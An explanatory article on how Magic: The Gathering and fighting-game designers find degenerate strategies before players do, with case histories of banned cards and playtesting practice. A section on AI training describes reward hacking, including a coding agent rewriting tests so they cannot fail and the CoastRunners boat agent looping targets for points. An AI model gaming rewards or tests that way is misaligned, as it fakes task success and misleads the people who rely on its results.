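# How Competitive Game Designers Find Degenerate Strategies Before Players Do

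## What a degenerate strategy is and why it is hard to find first

A degenerate strategy is an effective way of playing that the rules allow but that makes the game worse, either by crowding out other strategies or by defeating the purpose of the game. Players mostly use the term for competitive games, such as the fighting game *Street Fighter*, the strategy game *StarCraft* and the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A strategy in these games is a plan for winning, and it includes choices made before the match, such as which character to play or which sixty cards to put in a deck, as well as what the player does during it. Game companies look for degenerate strategies before release, but players regularly find ones the companies missed.

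*Magic*, a card game published by Wizards of the Coast, is a good game for learning the vocabulary. Each player builds a deck from a pool of printed cards before the game. A format is a set of rules for which cards may go into that deck. The Standard format requires at least sixty cards, allows no more than four copies of any card except basic lands, and admits only recent releases. Modern and Legacy have much larger card pools.

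A combo is two or more game pieces that together do far more than either does alone, sometimes in an endless loop. In 2025, a combo in Standard paired Vivi Ornitier, a creature that produces mana (the resource that pays for cards), with Agatha's Soul Cauldron, an artifact that can lend one creature's abilities to others. Together, they let several creatures make mana the way Vivi does. Decks with this pair took five or more of the top eight places at three major tournaments in a row. The game's designers admitted in *Banned and Restricted, November 10, 2025* (Klomparens et al., 2025) that the design team had failed to find the interaction.

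The metagame is the mix of strategies that players bring, and how that mix shifts as they respond to one another. A deck that beats red decks is a good choice only while plenty of people play red. *Banned and Restricted, June 29, 2026* (Klomparens and Klomparens, 2026) reports that one of the two breakout decks at a 2026 championship in the Historic format existed to beat the other.

When designers miss a degenerate strategy before release, the publisher can repair the game with a ban, errata or a balance patch. A ban removes a card, character or item from tournament play. Errata officially change what a printed card or rule does, though the text on existing copies stays the same. A balance patch is a software update that changes the strength of characters, items or cards in a digital game. Patches reach every player at once, unlike changes to printed cards.

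### How a strategy spoils a game

The most obvious failure is a strategy that wins too often. In August 2026, a Standard deck called Selesnya Offense was winning just over 57% of its matches on *Magic*'s online platform. That was high for the second most played deck, since a popular deck's win rate normally falls as opponents prepare for it. *Banned and Restricted, August 10, 2026* (Klomparens and Klomparens, 2026) compared the deck's numbers to those of the Vivi deck when that deck was hit by a ban, and removed Badgermole Cub, Selesnya Offense's central card, before results from the in-person season could confirm the problem.

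Whether a strategy is degenerate depends on how far ahead of the other options it is, since every game has a best option. *Playing to Win Overview*, an essay by the game designer David Sirlin, estimates that Akuma, a hidden character in *Super Street Fighter II Turbo*, would win nine or ten games out of ten against every other character. American players banned him almost as soon as they learned the code to select him.

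A strategy can also leave the opponent with no useful response even if it doesn't win too often. *Balancing Multiplayer Games, Part 2*, also by Sirlin, describes a match between two *Street Fighter* characters, Honda and Guile. If Honda lands a certain throw while Guile is in the corner, he can follow it with a sequence that virtually guarantees victory. Sirlin calls this a checkmate situation, meaning that one side has almost certainly won although the game is still running. Guile is still the heavy favourite overall because Honda rarely gets close enough to throw him, so someone who looked only at win rates would conclude that Honda needed help. Sirlin thinks such situations can be acceptable, but when he rebalanced the game he removed this one and gave Honda an easier way to get close in exchange.

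*Magic*'s designers call what Guile lacks in that corner "counterplay." They banned the card Screaming Nemesis in November 2025 partly because it shut off gaining life and blocking with large creatures, two of the usual answers to fast red decks.

Other strategies make matches tedious or unworkable. Amulet Titan, a long-established Modern deck, wins through intricate loops of cards that can delay a tournament, since a round cannot end until its last match does. In November 2025 Klomparens and colleagues left the deck alone but warned that they might act if it kept disrupting round times. Six months later, *Banned and Restricted, May 18, 2026* (Klomparens, 2026) announced a ban on Lotus Field, one of the deck's key cards. *New Bans, Restrictions Make Bold Changes to Modern, Legacy*, from the retailer Card Kingdom, lists tournament logistics among the reasons. The card Nadu, Winged Wisdom produced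 turns so long that Wizards of the Coast's *On Banning Nadu, Winged Wisdom in Modern* called the deck "a logistical nightmare", although the deck's strength was also a problem, as it won 59% of its matches at one tournament. In fighting games the usual complaint is a drawn-out ending. A *Marvel vs. Capcom 2* player who is down to one character against two or three has almost always lost, but both players must still finish the match.

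Designers detect these failures in different ways. They can find a strategy that wins too often by checking match results, and one that disrupts the schedule by timing matches. To notice that the losing player had nothing to do, someone usually has to watch the match or be the one who loses it.

### Why players will not hold back

Designers can't rely on players to avoid strategies that spoil the game. Sirlin's *Playing to Win*, in circulation since 2000, argues that people who want to win will use any legal strategy and are right to do so.

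A tournament counts wins and gives no credit for difficulty or style, yet many players condemn certain moves as "cheap". The standard example is the throw in fighting games. It exists to hurt an opponent who only blocks, but some players still refuse to use it twice in a row. Sirlin argues that such players have added their own rules and are now playing a different game from everyone else.

Players who hold back from using a strong tactic also don't find out whether it can be beaten. Most tactics that look unbeatable turn out to have counters, but players look for one only when somebody keeps beating them. *Street Fighter Alpha 2* had a bug that let a player land a devastating attack on a standing opponent who should have had time to crouch and block. This became the dominant tactic, but players then learned to interrupt it, and the game was still excellent, according to *What Should Be Banned?*,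 a chapter of Sirlin's book. Players would not have learned this if they had agreed never to use the bug.

Sometimes a strategy has no counter, and playing to win makes the game less fun. When that happens, Sirlin says, "I hold the game developer responsible, not the player." Tournament organisers can ban some of these strategies, but a ban has to be enforceable and its target clearly defined. A card is clearly defined because it is either in the deck or not. "Camping", or sitting in one spot in a shooting game, is not. If organisers forbid camping for three minutes, the best players will sit still for two minutes and fifty-nine seconds. Where no clear ban is possible, the game's designer has to fix the problem.

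Players do sometimes hold back, and Sirlin himself gives the best example. Japanese tournaments never formally banned Akuma, but the top players had an unwritten agreement not to use him. They seem to have treated Old Sagat the same way. He may not even be the best of the remaining characters, but he beats half the cast with little effort. Sirlin, who had ten years of tournament results to go on, found the restraint on Old Sagat barely reasonable.

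The Japanese players' informal agreement is a real exception, but it should not reassure designers much. The players reached it after they knew what the characters could do, in a community small enough for the leading players to share a norm, and a few people still broke it. Sirlin also assumes more than his argument needs. Not every player has to be ruthless, because a few determined ones are enough if everyone else can copy what they find.

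### Why designers are outnumbered

The numbers in this part are made up for illustration. Suppose a format contains 3,000 cards. They form 3,000 × 2,999 / 2 = 4,498,500 different pairs, any of which might be a combo, and about 4.5 billion triples. A team that spent one minute on each pair would need roughly 75,000 hours for the pairs alone.

Checking one changed card is far easier, because it forms only 2,999 pairs with the rest of the pool. Those would take about fifty hours to check at the same rate, so a designer who changes a card late in development could in principle recheck every pair. But the same card also belongs to about 4.5 million triples, which is too many for anyone to recheck.

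Testers play a game for far fewer hours in total than its players do. Twelve testers who each play 20 hours a week for 26 weeks put in 6,240 hours. If 100,000 players each play for two hours on the first day, they put in 200,000 hours. Wizards of the Coast's *Banned and Restricted Lists* mentions "hundreds of hours" of testing before release, and says the complexity of *Magic* makes it nearly impossible to predict every interaction between new cards and old ones.

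A simple model turns hours into chances. Let p be the probability that one hour of play uncovers a particular degenerate strategy. The chance of missing it in that hour is 1 − p, and the chance of missing it for n hours in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. So:

P(found) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p = 1/50,000, the testers, with n = 6,240, find the strategy about 12% of the time. The players, with n = 200,000, find it on the first day about 98% of the time. To match the players, the company would need about 385 testers instead of twelve.

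The model assumes that each hour is an independent draw, which is wrong for both groups. Testers who share an office share assumptions, and a tester who has decided that a card is harmless will keep ignoring it next week. Most players copy published decks, so many of those 200,000 hours repeat one another. Both effects make the useful n smaller than the raw count. But copying also spreads discoveries quickly, so a strategy that one player finds can become common knowledge overnight.

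The value of p also varies from person to person. An expert who suspects a card and spends the afternoon trying to break it is worth many hours of ordinary play. If directed search multiplies p by ten, the testers' chance rises from 12% to about 71%. To match the players' chance on the first day, it would have to multiply p by about 32, and the players' chance keeps growing after that.

Some strategies are also much harder to find than one with p = 1/50,000. Klomparens and Klomparens observed in June 2026 that exploring all of Standard's potential strategies can take months, and that strong decks now appear long after the cards in them go on sale. At p = 1/5,000,000, the players have a 4% chance of finding the strategy on the first day. The testers stopped at release, but if the players keep up the same pace for two months, their chance passes 90%.

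The card pool also keeps changing, and playtesting cannot find combos with cards that do not exist yet. *Magic*'s designers tested Proft's Eidetic Memory, a card that rewards drawing other cards, when the Standard format had few good partners for it. They predicted a fun deck of middling strength, and for that format they were right. Seven months later a new set supplied a better partner, further sets added more, and in November 2025 the designers banned the card.

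Finding a strong strategy doesn't establish that it is degenerate. Sirlin reckons that 99% of claims that something is too powerful to allow are wrong. Testers make the same mistake when they report that a tactic has no counter because they haven't found one yet, or when they settle on the best strategy they know and miss a better one. A designer who weakened everything testers complained about would ruin many things that were fine.

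*Balancing Multiplayer Games, Part 4* argues that designers can't mathematically work out the best way to play a game if they have designed it well. If a designer can solve a game, its players can too, and once they know the solution, most of the interesting decisions are gone. A poker player, garcia1000, tried to solve Sirlin's online card game *Kongai*, starting with endgames in which each side had one character left and everything else was fixed. Each position took dozens of pages of forum posts to solve, and dozens of solved positions would still have covered less than 0.00001% of the game.

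### The same problem in AI training

People who train AI models face a similar search. In reinforcement learning, a developer trains an agent by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. The agent acts and is scored in an environment, which consists of the task, the tools and the simulated world. A rule called the reward function turns the agent's behavior into that number. Often a program called a verifier checks the result and assigns the reward. For a coding task, it might run tests on the agent's code and give the reward if they all pass.

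An exploit is an unintended way to succeed in a game or training task. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the intended task, as when a coding agent rewrites the tests so they cannot fail.

*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, a 2016 post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, describes what became the standard example. OpenAI had trained an agent to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the goal is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers had assumed that a high score would go with good racing. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. It scored about 20% more on average than human players, even though it caught fire, rammed other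 boats and went the wrong way along the track.

Judged by score alone, that was excellent play. A human racer might have felt silly circling a lagoon, and the Japanese agreement over Akuma depended on people who could all see that he spoiled the game. The boat agent had only its score to guide it. A long training run can also include as many attempts as players make on a game's release day, all before the public has seen the model, and training makes every exploit that earns reward more likely to recur. The developer therefore needs to find the flaw in the environment before the run begins, and auditors have started to measure how many environments contain one.

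## How internal playtest teams search for broken strategies

Wizards of the Coast spends about two and a half years designing and testing a *Magic* set, then another six months making and distributing it. Mark Rosewater, the game's head designer, described the process in a 2026 article for the company. Staff play with unfinished cards at every stage, but what they want to learn varies.

A test for fun shows whether people enjoy using the cards, and a test for balance shows whether cards, colours and decks are close enough in strength to give players real choices. In a test for breakage, testers look for the worst thing a determined player could do. One game rarely serves all three purposes, because testers have to play weak cards to learn whether they are fun, but to learn whether a card is broken they have to ignore most of the set and combine that card with its strongest partners.

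### Exploratory, vision and set design

Exploratory design lasts two or three months. The team tries out mechanics, which are rules or abilities that many cards in the set will share. Each designer brings a deck of 30 or 40 cards, of which 4 to 12 use the new mechanic and most of the rest are simple existing cards. After playing one another's decks, the designers sort the mechanics into good, bad and needing more work. They normally leave out rare cards, limit themselves to one or two copies of anything else, and use lands that produce both of the deck's colours, so that nobody wastes a game waiting for the right mana. This gives them a feel for a mechanic in a short meeting, but a dangerous mechanic can look harmless because the decks lack the rare cards and extra copies that a tournament combo would depend on.

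In vision design, four to six people spend four months choosing mechanics and writing the first card file, the working list of cards in the set. They mostly play Limited, in which players build decks from a small supply of the new cards instead of bringing their own. For the first games the team assigns each player's colours, because designers who could choose drifted toward black and red, which have more creature-removal spells. Afterwards they discuss what they enjoyed. By the third month they are drafting, taking turns to pick cards from packs, and they invite colleagues who haven't watched the set evolve to get their first impressions.

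A specialist in game balance on the vision team sets rough mana costs so that every card is about equally strong. Rosewater explains that otherwise nobody plays the weak cards, and the team learns nothing about them. Wizards of the Coast's *Nuts and Bolts 17 Finding Your Mechanics Part 2* likewise advises getting costs roughly right for early playtests and leaving the balance of the whole set for later. These costs are placeholders, so a card that is harmless at four mana in vision design may be broken if it is printed at three.

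The set design team replaces many of the cards, adjusts their costs and drafts the set every week. By now the testers want to know how particular cards interact with the rest of the set. Other staff play drafts outside the team's meetings and fill in surveys, often while the set's lead designer watches. The team also builds decks like those of players with small collections, with four copies of a common card but only one of any rare. These games are good for spotting a creature whose cost is too high or a colour that nobody wants. Testers learn much less from them about tournaments, where players will bring four copies of the best rare and combine it with anything else the format allows.

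### Playing a year ahead

The last stage, play design, overlaps with set design. Its competitive team builds Standard decks from the cards that will be legal about a year later and plays them in an internal league, the Future Future League. Members play both tournaments and casual games, and meet regularly to discuss the results and ask the set designers for changes. The same team also drafts the set to balance Limited play, and usually settles the cards' final costs during a full day of drafts away from the office.

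The league's name comes from its predecessor, the Future League, which played only six months ahead. According to MTG Wiki's *Future Future League*, that gave testers enough time to find problems but not enough to fix them. Today's schedule shows why, since production and distribution alone take six months. The company's research and development department (R&D) moved the league six months further ahead and added a second "Future" to its name.

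While the league plays, the set designers usually suspend their regular meetings and lock the card file. If a designer strengthened a card on Wednesday, Monday's games would no longer show how strong it was. Those games might also mislead the testers about other cards, since one stronger card can change which decks are worth playing. After the league has collected its data, the set's lead designer works through changes with the play design leads. The changed cards get some further testing, but the most thorough testing happens before the last changes.

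### Why Wizards formed Play Design

The league barely existed when Wizards hired Gerry Thompson, a professional player, as a contractor to test the 2014 set *Khans of Tarkir*. When he arrived, he asked to see the league's decks and found hardly any. No team was dedicated to the league, and people with other duties had stopped building decks for it. Thompson writes in *The Untold Stories From Developing Khans of Tarkir* that he and one other contractor, Adam Prosak, then did most of the testing for Constructed play, in which players bring prepared decks. According to MTG Wiki, their best decks were no match for the ones professionals brought to the first major tournament with the set after only two weeks of practice.

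Wizards of the Coast announced a permanent team, Play Design, in May 2017. Rosewater explained in *Vision Design, Set Design, and Play Design* that R&D wasn't spending enough time on tournament play and was missing problem cards it should have caught. The company staffed the team with some of its own designers and recruits from the Pro Tour, Magic's top professional circuit.

The announcement came three weeks after an embarrassing ban, but the team's first manager, Dan Burdick, told the podcaster Sam Tang that R&D had conceived the team before many of that year's bans. Burdick said that testing "ends up falling off" when people get busy. Having a team whose main job is testing keeps other work from crowding it out. The team also gets involved earlier, with a play designer on each set's team from the beginning, when mechanics are still easy to change.

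Play Design at first handled both competitive and casual play. In October 2021 Melissa DeTora, a former professional player on the team, announced a separate group for Commander, a popular multiplayer format, and other casual play. MTG Rocks' *WotC Announces Former MTG Pro Player to Head New Division of R&D* (2021) lists some of the questions DeTora wanted the group to ask about a card, none of which is about win rates: how often it is likely to turn up, whether it is still fun when it turns up a lot, and how much fun it is for the whole table. The casual team now has a Casual Play League, which tests Commander decks, while the Future Future League tests Standard.

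### What the league can predict

In a 2017 interview with Hipsters of the Coast, a *Magic* news site, Burdick said that the league's testers have a good idea of the general types of deck that players will bring but can't tell how the balance among them will shift. A deck that the league found interesting but inconsistent might be the perfect choice one weekend.

The team therefore tries to make sure that every strong strategy has a counter. Burdick told Tang that the disaster case is when testers find an incredibly powerful deck and even a deck built entirely to beat it can't win more than half their games. Testers can check for a degenerate strategy this way without predicting the metagame, but they need to build the opposing deck well, since a poor one would make a beatable strategy look unstoppable.

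The designers also add cards that could answer problems they haven't found yet. Bryan Hawley, who led the team at the time, calls these "probabilistic shots" in his 2019 article *Play Design Lessons Learned*. Some of these cards fail. Ravager Wurm was meant to punish certain powerful lands but was too weak to do so, and Veil of Summer was so strong that it became a problem itself.

Most of this work concerns Standard. Burdick said that the team considers whether a card would be too good for older formats, but that properly testing how a few new cards would change Legacy is too hard. Those formats contain so many powerful answers that they tend to adapt. GerryT had received similar orders earlier, when the league was testing *Khans of Tarkir*, and that set shows the risk. Blue was one of the least played colours at the drafts away from the office, and Treasure Cruise, a blue card with a high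 mana cost that lets a player draw three cards, was routinely among the last picks. The lead developer reduced its cost to help blue. In the league, testers had preferred a similar card, Dig Through Time, because it cost less. After release both cards broke Modern, which the league wasn't testing. The change to Treasure Cruise was a sensible response to a balance test, but nobody had checked its effect in a larger card pool.

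The designers do apply some rules of thumb to the oldest formats. One of these is Vintage, which allows almost every card ever printed. In the June 2026 announcement by Klomparens and Klomparens, their colleague Eric Engelhard, who wrote the part on Vintage, warned that a new card, The Fantasticar, might cause trouble there. It can suddenly attack for 16 damage in the first few turns, and players start with 20 life. The design was within the team's internal limits at the time, but those limits keep changing, and the card might not have passed by the time it was released.

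### Contractor sprints for *Modern Horizons*

Wizards of the Coast's *Modern Horizons* sets skip Standard and go straight into Modern, so a league built around Standard is little use for testing them. For the second and third sets, the company brought in a small group of contractors to work with a few play designers in a dedicated sprint. Michael Majors, the lead designer of *Modern Horizons 3*, described the arrangement in a company article about a card that went wrong. The sprint lasted fewer weeks than ordinary league testing, but the group had no other responsibilities and could play far more each week.

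The sprint solves Burdick's problem of testing giving way to other work, but the design continues to change after the sprint ends. As with every release, people from various departments then review the set and can ask for changes. The contractors have finished playing by this point, so a card changed during the reviews may go to print without anyone playtesting the new version, as Nadu, Winged Wisdom did. Majors believes that things would have gone better if the contractors had been able to examine the final version.

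### What testers caught

The public learns that testers caught a broken card before release only if a designer tells the story, so it is hard to say how often testing works. The stories designers have told show what catching one involves.

The *Modern Horizons 3* group found a problem with an early version of Amped Raptor, a creature that worked much like the cascade mechanic. Cascade turns up cards from the deck until it reaches a cheaper spell, then casts that spell free. Players built decks to cast Glimpse of Tomorrow this way, which shuffles everything a player has in play back into the deck and deals out a random replacement. Majors says the deck wasn't too strong, but its combo turns took a very long time and people didn't enjoy the games. Checking win rates alone would have missed this problem. The designers altered Amped Raptor several times, but the combo survived each change, so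 they redesigned the card.

GerryT's testing of Empty the Pits shows why small fixes can fail. The card creates an army of Zombies, whose size depends on how much mana the player spends. It also has delve, which lets a player remove cards from their own discard pile instead of paying generic mana, the part of a cost that any colour can cover. GerryT built a deck that filled the discard pile quickly and made enough Zombies to win on turn four. Raising the generic cost does little to slow such a deck, because the player can cover it with discarded cards. Delve can't cover black mana, but versions of the card that required one or two black mana could still win on turn four. The printed card requires four, so a player casting it on turn four would have no mana left for defence. The deck had to slow down by a turn or two, which made an ordinary control deck the better choice.

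GerryT's first catch was an accident. *Khans of Tarkir* was supposed to encourage three-colour decks, which need lands that come into play tapped and can't be used until the next turn. The lead developer, Erik Lauer, had kept good two-mana cards scarce so that players could survive a slow start. But the file contained Rattleclaw Mystic, a one-mana creature that produced mana, and Standard already had another. GerryT built green decks with four copies of each and ignored most of the three-colour cards. When colleagues asked why, GerryT explained that the three-colour decks looked slow and clumsy and that the green decks would easily beat them. The team raised Rattleclaw Mystic's cost to two. GerryT, who had just arrived from professional tournament play, had found the flaw in Lauer's plan by building the decks that looked strongest, without being asked to search for one.

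Finding a problem did not always lead to a fix. Prosak got Liliana of the Veil, a powerful card, removed from another set, but only after a struggle that GerryT considered unnecessary. When GerryT said that Siege Rhino drained a lot of life, the other designers left the number alone, and the card came to dominate Standard. GerryT thinks they wanted proof from a newcomer, and there was no time left to produce any.

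GerryT says the group also had a massive blind spot for combo decks. Mons Johnson, who worked on another game in the same office, was the first to notice that Jeskai Ascendancy and Sylvan Caryatid might form a combo. His version wasn't overwhelming, and nobody on the team knew how to improve it, so they probably gave it too little attention. The team instead spent time on forty-minute games against slow control decks, which GerryT thought couldn't teach them anything new. Those games added to n in the earlier calculation, but their p was close to zero.

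### The case for trying to break cards

Before Wizards announced Play Design, the columnist SaffronOlive argued in MTGGoldfish's *Future Future League* (2017) that Wizards' internal testers weren't really trying to break anything. The article examines decks that Wizards had published from that testing. Smuggler's Copter, which Wizards later banned from Standard, appeared in only four of the thirteen decks from its set's testing, and one of those had just two copies. Emrakul, the Promised End, which was also banned, appeared in one of seventeen decks. SaffronOlive thought these looked like pleasant decks for trying out new cards, whereas professional teams start from the most powerful thing they can imagine doing and work backwards.

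The decklists are weak evidence on their own. Wizards chose which ones to publish, and some of the cards changed during testing, so the testers may have been right to leave out an earlier version. SaffronOlive acknowledges having limited information. But a former professional's description of play inside the company supports the same conclusion. In Card Kingdom's *Making Magic with Melissa DeTora*, DeTora recalls people playing quickly, taking back moves and stopping to discuss whether an interaction was fun. DeTora had arrived with a tournament player's mindset and found it hard to learn that winning was not the goal. Those habits are good for testing whether a card is fun, but a player looking for a broken deck needs to care about winning.

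SaffronOlive proposed "break the card" days, on which testers would receive one card and a list of everything else in Standard and try to do the most absurd thing possible. By the earlier estimate, checking one card against every possible partner takes about fifty hours, so seven people could do it in a day. They could not do this for every card in a set, so someone would have to choose which cards to test, and testers would still miss a broken card that nobody suspected. Some of Play Design's testers were soon doing something similar on their own. Burdick told Tang that Pete Ingram, a contractor, began the day by thinking of decks to build, and that the aim might be to find the most broken idea or to test a new card's limits.

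The other proposal was to hire eight or sixteen professionals for a year to test alongside the existing league. Wizards did recruit professionals for Play Design, but gave them a broader job. Hawley insists that the group has to be "a design team, not simply a playtesting team", because testing is useful only if it leads to a decision about how strong a card should be. Amped Raptor supports this view, because even after the combo was found, designing a version without it took several attempts.

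Hawley makes this point while explaining how the team missed Oko, Thief of Crowns, in 2019, and the explanation also partly supports SaffronOlive. The team kept redesigning Oko to make it fun, while also reworking the decks and costs around it, and lost sight of how powerful it had become. By then the team included former professionals, so hiring good players had not been enough. A designer trying to make the fifth version of a card fun is in a poor position to look for ways to break it. Colleagues who hadn't worked on the card could spend a day trying to break the final text without taking any design work away from Play Design.

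A working combo isn't automatically a flaw, so a playtest team would need to know what makes one a problem. Jadine Klomparens of Play Design has said that the team wants combo decks to be a relevant part of Standard, according to Star City Games' *Magic Play Design Team To Keep An Eye On Stock Up*. The team was happy for a while with a combo deck built around the card Omniscience, and acted only after another card made it too fast and consistent.

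SaffronOlive's first demand was that Wizards stop changing cards after testing, except in extreme cases. Rosewater rejected a similar demand after the Nadu ban. In *The Nadu Situation*, he argued that many more broken cards would reach players without late changes, and that the public sees only the late changes that fail, not the ones that fix something. He added that there is always a last day for changes, and moving it earlier only leaves fewer rounds of improvement. Both points are reasonable, but designers can still treat some late changes as riskier than others. Weakening a card in a way that everyone understands is much safer than giving it a new ability.

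Majors concluded from Nadu that a designer who can't work out what a card's new text will do should ask more people, and if they can't work it out either, fall back on something the team understands better. This rule would catch changes that designers know they don't understand, but it probably wouldn't have caught Treasure Cruise, because lowering a card's mana cost looks like a change everyone understands.

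## Four Magic cards that passed testing and then broke tournaments

Majors drew his lesson from Nadu, a card that went to print with text nobody had playtested. Wizards of the Coast had made the same mistake twenty years earlier with Skullclamp, and a similar one in 2019 with Oko, Thief of Crowns. With Felidar Guardian, in 2017, the testers instead missed an endless loop it formed with a card that was already on sale.

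### Skullclamp (2004)

Skullclamp is an Equipment, a kind of artifact that a player attaches to a creature. The *Skullclamp* page on mtg.wtf, a card database, gives the card's release date as 6 February 2004. Skullclamp costs one mana to cast and one more each time its owner attaches it. The creature gets +1/−1, meaning one more power (the damage it deals) and one less toughness (the damage it can take). When that creature dies, Skullclamp's owner draws two cards.

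A player can spend one mana to attach Skullclamp to a creature with one toughness. This reduces the creature's toughness to zero, which kills it, and the player draws two cards. Skullclamp stays in play, so the player can use it again on the next creature. Players normally draw one card a turn, and many decks can make small creatures in batches. In an answer on a board-game forum, bwDraco compares the result to Ancestral Recall, a famously overpowered early card that draws three cards for one mana.

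The testers had seen a much weaker version of Skullclamp than the one that was printed. According to Card Kingdom's summary of "Skullclamp, We Hardly Knew Ye", an article Aaron Forsythe of Wizards wrote a few days after the ban, the card originally cost three mana to cast and two to attach, and it didn't change the creature's power or toughness. After spending five mana, a player still had to wait for the creature to die. For the same five mana, a player can cast the printed version and attach it four times, killing four small creatures and drawing eight cards.

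Late in development, R&D decided to make the set's Equipment stronger. A June 2004 column on Star City Games mentions another version of Skullclamp that gave +1/+2, so the card probably changed more than once. Going from +2 toughness to −1 looks like a way to weaken it. According to the column, the lost toughness encouraged players to kill their own creatures, although at first glance it seemed to balance the two free cards.

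About a month of testing remained, but nobody thought to try the new version. The column quotes Forsythe as saying that R&D often sent a memo urging people to try a card again when a change was likely to affect tournament testing. Nobody sent one about Skullclamp. The columnist, who was defending R&D, asked whether a small change to a piece of "junk equipment" deserved a memo.

Players quickly saw the problem. Even the company's own preview article, by Mark Gottlieb, suggested using Skullclamp with Birds of Paradise, a creature with one toughness, to draw through a deck. Library of Leng's *Pizzeria Uno*, an early player's review of the set, describes a Limited game in which Skullclamp had drawn sixteen extra cards by the sixth turn, so the card's power was clear even without a finely tuned tournament deck.

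Three weeks after the card's release, Wizards held a Pro Tour in Kobe for decks built only from the latest group of sets. Card Kingdom says that artifact decks with Skullclamp dominated the event, although the columnist, writing that June, remembered the early signs from Kobe as reassuring. The card's strength was clearer at the 2004 regional championships, where nearly every deck that won by attacking with creatures used it, according to Star City Games' *From Right Field*. Wizards banned it from Standard in June, four months after release, in the format's first ban in five years. Justin, a player writing on a *Magic* newsgroup, had assumed that R&D made the card so strong on purpose to test the limit, and was stunned to learn that nobody there had considered it a problem.

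### Felidar Guardian and Saheeli Rai (2017)

Saheeli Rai is a planeswalker, a type of card that stays in play and has a loyalty total. Its owner can use one of its abilities each turn, and each ability adds or subtracts loyalty. Opponents can attack a planeswalker to reduce its loyalty, and it leaves play at zero. Saheeli enters play with three loyalty. One of its abilities subtracts two loyalty and copies one of its owner's creatures or artifacts until the end of the turn. The copy has haste, so a copied creature can attack immediately, whereas most creatures have to wait a turn.

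Felidar Guardian is a four-mana cat with one power. When it enters play, its owner may remove another of their own cards from play and return it at once. With both cards, a player can do the following:

1. Cast Felidar Guardian while Saheeli is in play.
2. Spend two of Saheeli's loyalty to copy the Guardian.
3. When the copy enters play, use its ability to remove Saheeli and bring it back.
4. Repeat from step 2. Under the rules the returned Saheeli is a new card, with three loyalty and an ability nobody has used yet this turn.

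Each repetition of the loop costs no mana and adds another cat that can attack immediately. Twenty cats are enough to kill an opponent who has 20 life and no blockers, and the player can make as many as they like. Saheeli costs three mana and the Guardian costs four, so a player could cast them on turns three and four and win on turn four.

Saheeli gives haste to the copies of Felidar Guardian, although the magazine Tabletop Gaming reported that Felidar Guardian itself has haste. The combo depends on haste because the copies disappear at the end of the turn and could not otherwise attack.

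Neither card needed a late change to make the loop possible. Saheeli Rai came out in the fall of 2016, and Felidar Guardian followed a few months later in the next set, *Aether Revolt* (Hipsters of the Coast, 2017). The Future Future League plays about a year ahead, so its testers should have had both designs long before either was on sale. Players spotted the loop before *Aether Revolt* was released, according to Cardboard Republic's *Magic Banned & Restricted Updates April 2017* (2017).

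The combo became one of the main decks in Standard, held back mostly by Mardu Vehicles, a fast deck built around the card Heart of Kiran. Wizards of the Coast left both halves of the combo legal in its *April 24, 2017, Banned and Restricted Announcement* (2017), where Forsythe, by then senior design director, explained why. A new set, *Amonkhet*, was about to arrive and might change the format. Banning a card too early could also remove one that would have turned out to be fine, or create a worse problem. R&D planned to look again a few weeks after the next Pro Tour.

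That same day, Wizards released *Amonkhet* online ahead of its formal release, a first for any set. Two days later it banned Felidar Guardian in an addendum. CoolStuffInc's *Felidar Guardian Added to Standard Banned List* quotes Forsythe's explanation that R&D had expected to need a few weeks to understand the new format, but the online results were clear in two days. The combo made up about 40% of the decks that had won four or five of their five matches in online leagues. (Tabletop Gaming misreported this as 40% of all league decks.) That figure alone doesn't show how strong the combo was, since an average deck played by 40% of people would also make up 40% of the winners. But Forsythe added that the combo's win-loss record had improved since *Amonkhet* arrived, and that Mardu Vehicles had fallen behind.

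Forsythe admitted that R&D shouldn't let combos like this "get out the door in the first place" and promised changes to internal testing. Wizards announced the Play Design team three weeks later.

### Oko, Thief of Crowns (2019)

Oko is a planeswalker that costs three mana and starts with four loyalty. One ability adds two loyalty and makes a Food, an artifact that its owner can trade in to gain life. Another adds one loyalty and turns any creature or artifact into an Elk with three power, three toughness and no abilities. The last removes five loyalty and lets Oko's owner swap one of their creatures or artifacts for an opponent's creature with three power or less.

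A player who casts Oko on turn three can immediately make a Food, which raises Oko's loyalty to six. On turn four, the player can turn the Food into an Elk, a good-sized 3/3 creature that can attack or protect Oko. If the opponent has played something better, such as an expensive dragon, the player can turn that into a plain Elk instead. Either choice raises Oko's loyalty to seven, which makes Oko harder to remove. None of this requires a combo, and anyone who casts the card can see what it does.

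The testers had worked with several quite different versions of Oko. Hawley recounts that earlier ones drew most of their strength from a much broader ability to steal things, which was even less fun for the opponent than the Elks. During the late redesigns that followed, the testers failed to appreciate that Oko could cancel out nearly every kind of card that stays in play.

Hawley also describes two assumptions that probably made the card look safer. The team relied on opponents being able to attack a planeswalker, but an opponent may have few creatures to attack with when one arrives on turn three. R&D had also spent the previous year deliberately making Standard more powerful, so a strong new card was not in itself a warning sign.

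*Throne of Eldraine*, the set containing Oko, went on sale on 4 October 2019, and Wizards banned Oko from Standard a little over six weeks later, on 18 November. The card was also too strong for formats with larger card pools. Oko, Skullclamp and Nadu were still on Modern's banned list in May 2026, according to the *Magic* site Draftsim.

Hawley doesn't say whether anyone played with the final version of Oko before it went to print. The late change was clearly part of the problem, but the testers may have played with that version and still underrated it.

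### Nadu, Winged Wisdom (2024)

For almost all of *Modern Horizons 3*'s development, Nadu was a three-mana flying bird with two abilities. One let its owner cast creatures and other cards that stay in play at unusual times, such as during the opponent's turn. The other gave its owner a card whenever an opponent aimed a spell or ability at something the owner controlled. Lands went straight into play, and other cards went into the owner's hand. Majors writes in his Wizards of the Coast article that this version was strong against opponents who tried to disrupt it, but the testers saw it as a supporting card.

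After the contractors' sprint ended, reviewers worried about what the first ability would do in Commander. Majors removed it, but then it wasn't clear who would want the card, so he rewrote it for Commander players who like to build a deck around one card. The printed Nadu gives each of its owner's creatures the card-drawing ability, which works up to twice per creature each turn, even when the owner does the targeting.

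Shuko is an old Equipment that a player can attach to a creature for no mana. Attaching it targets the creature, so each use gives Nadu's owner a card, as MTG Rocks' *Wizards Admits Recently Banned MTG Card Was a Design Mistake* (2024) explains. A player with Nadu and four other creatures can target all five twice and get ten cards. Some will be lands, which go into play. If the player also has Springheart Nantuko, each land makes a new creature, which can be targeted twice for two more cards. The player can go through the whole deck this way. Outrider en-Kor, another old card, can also target creatures for no mana.

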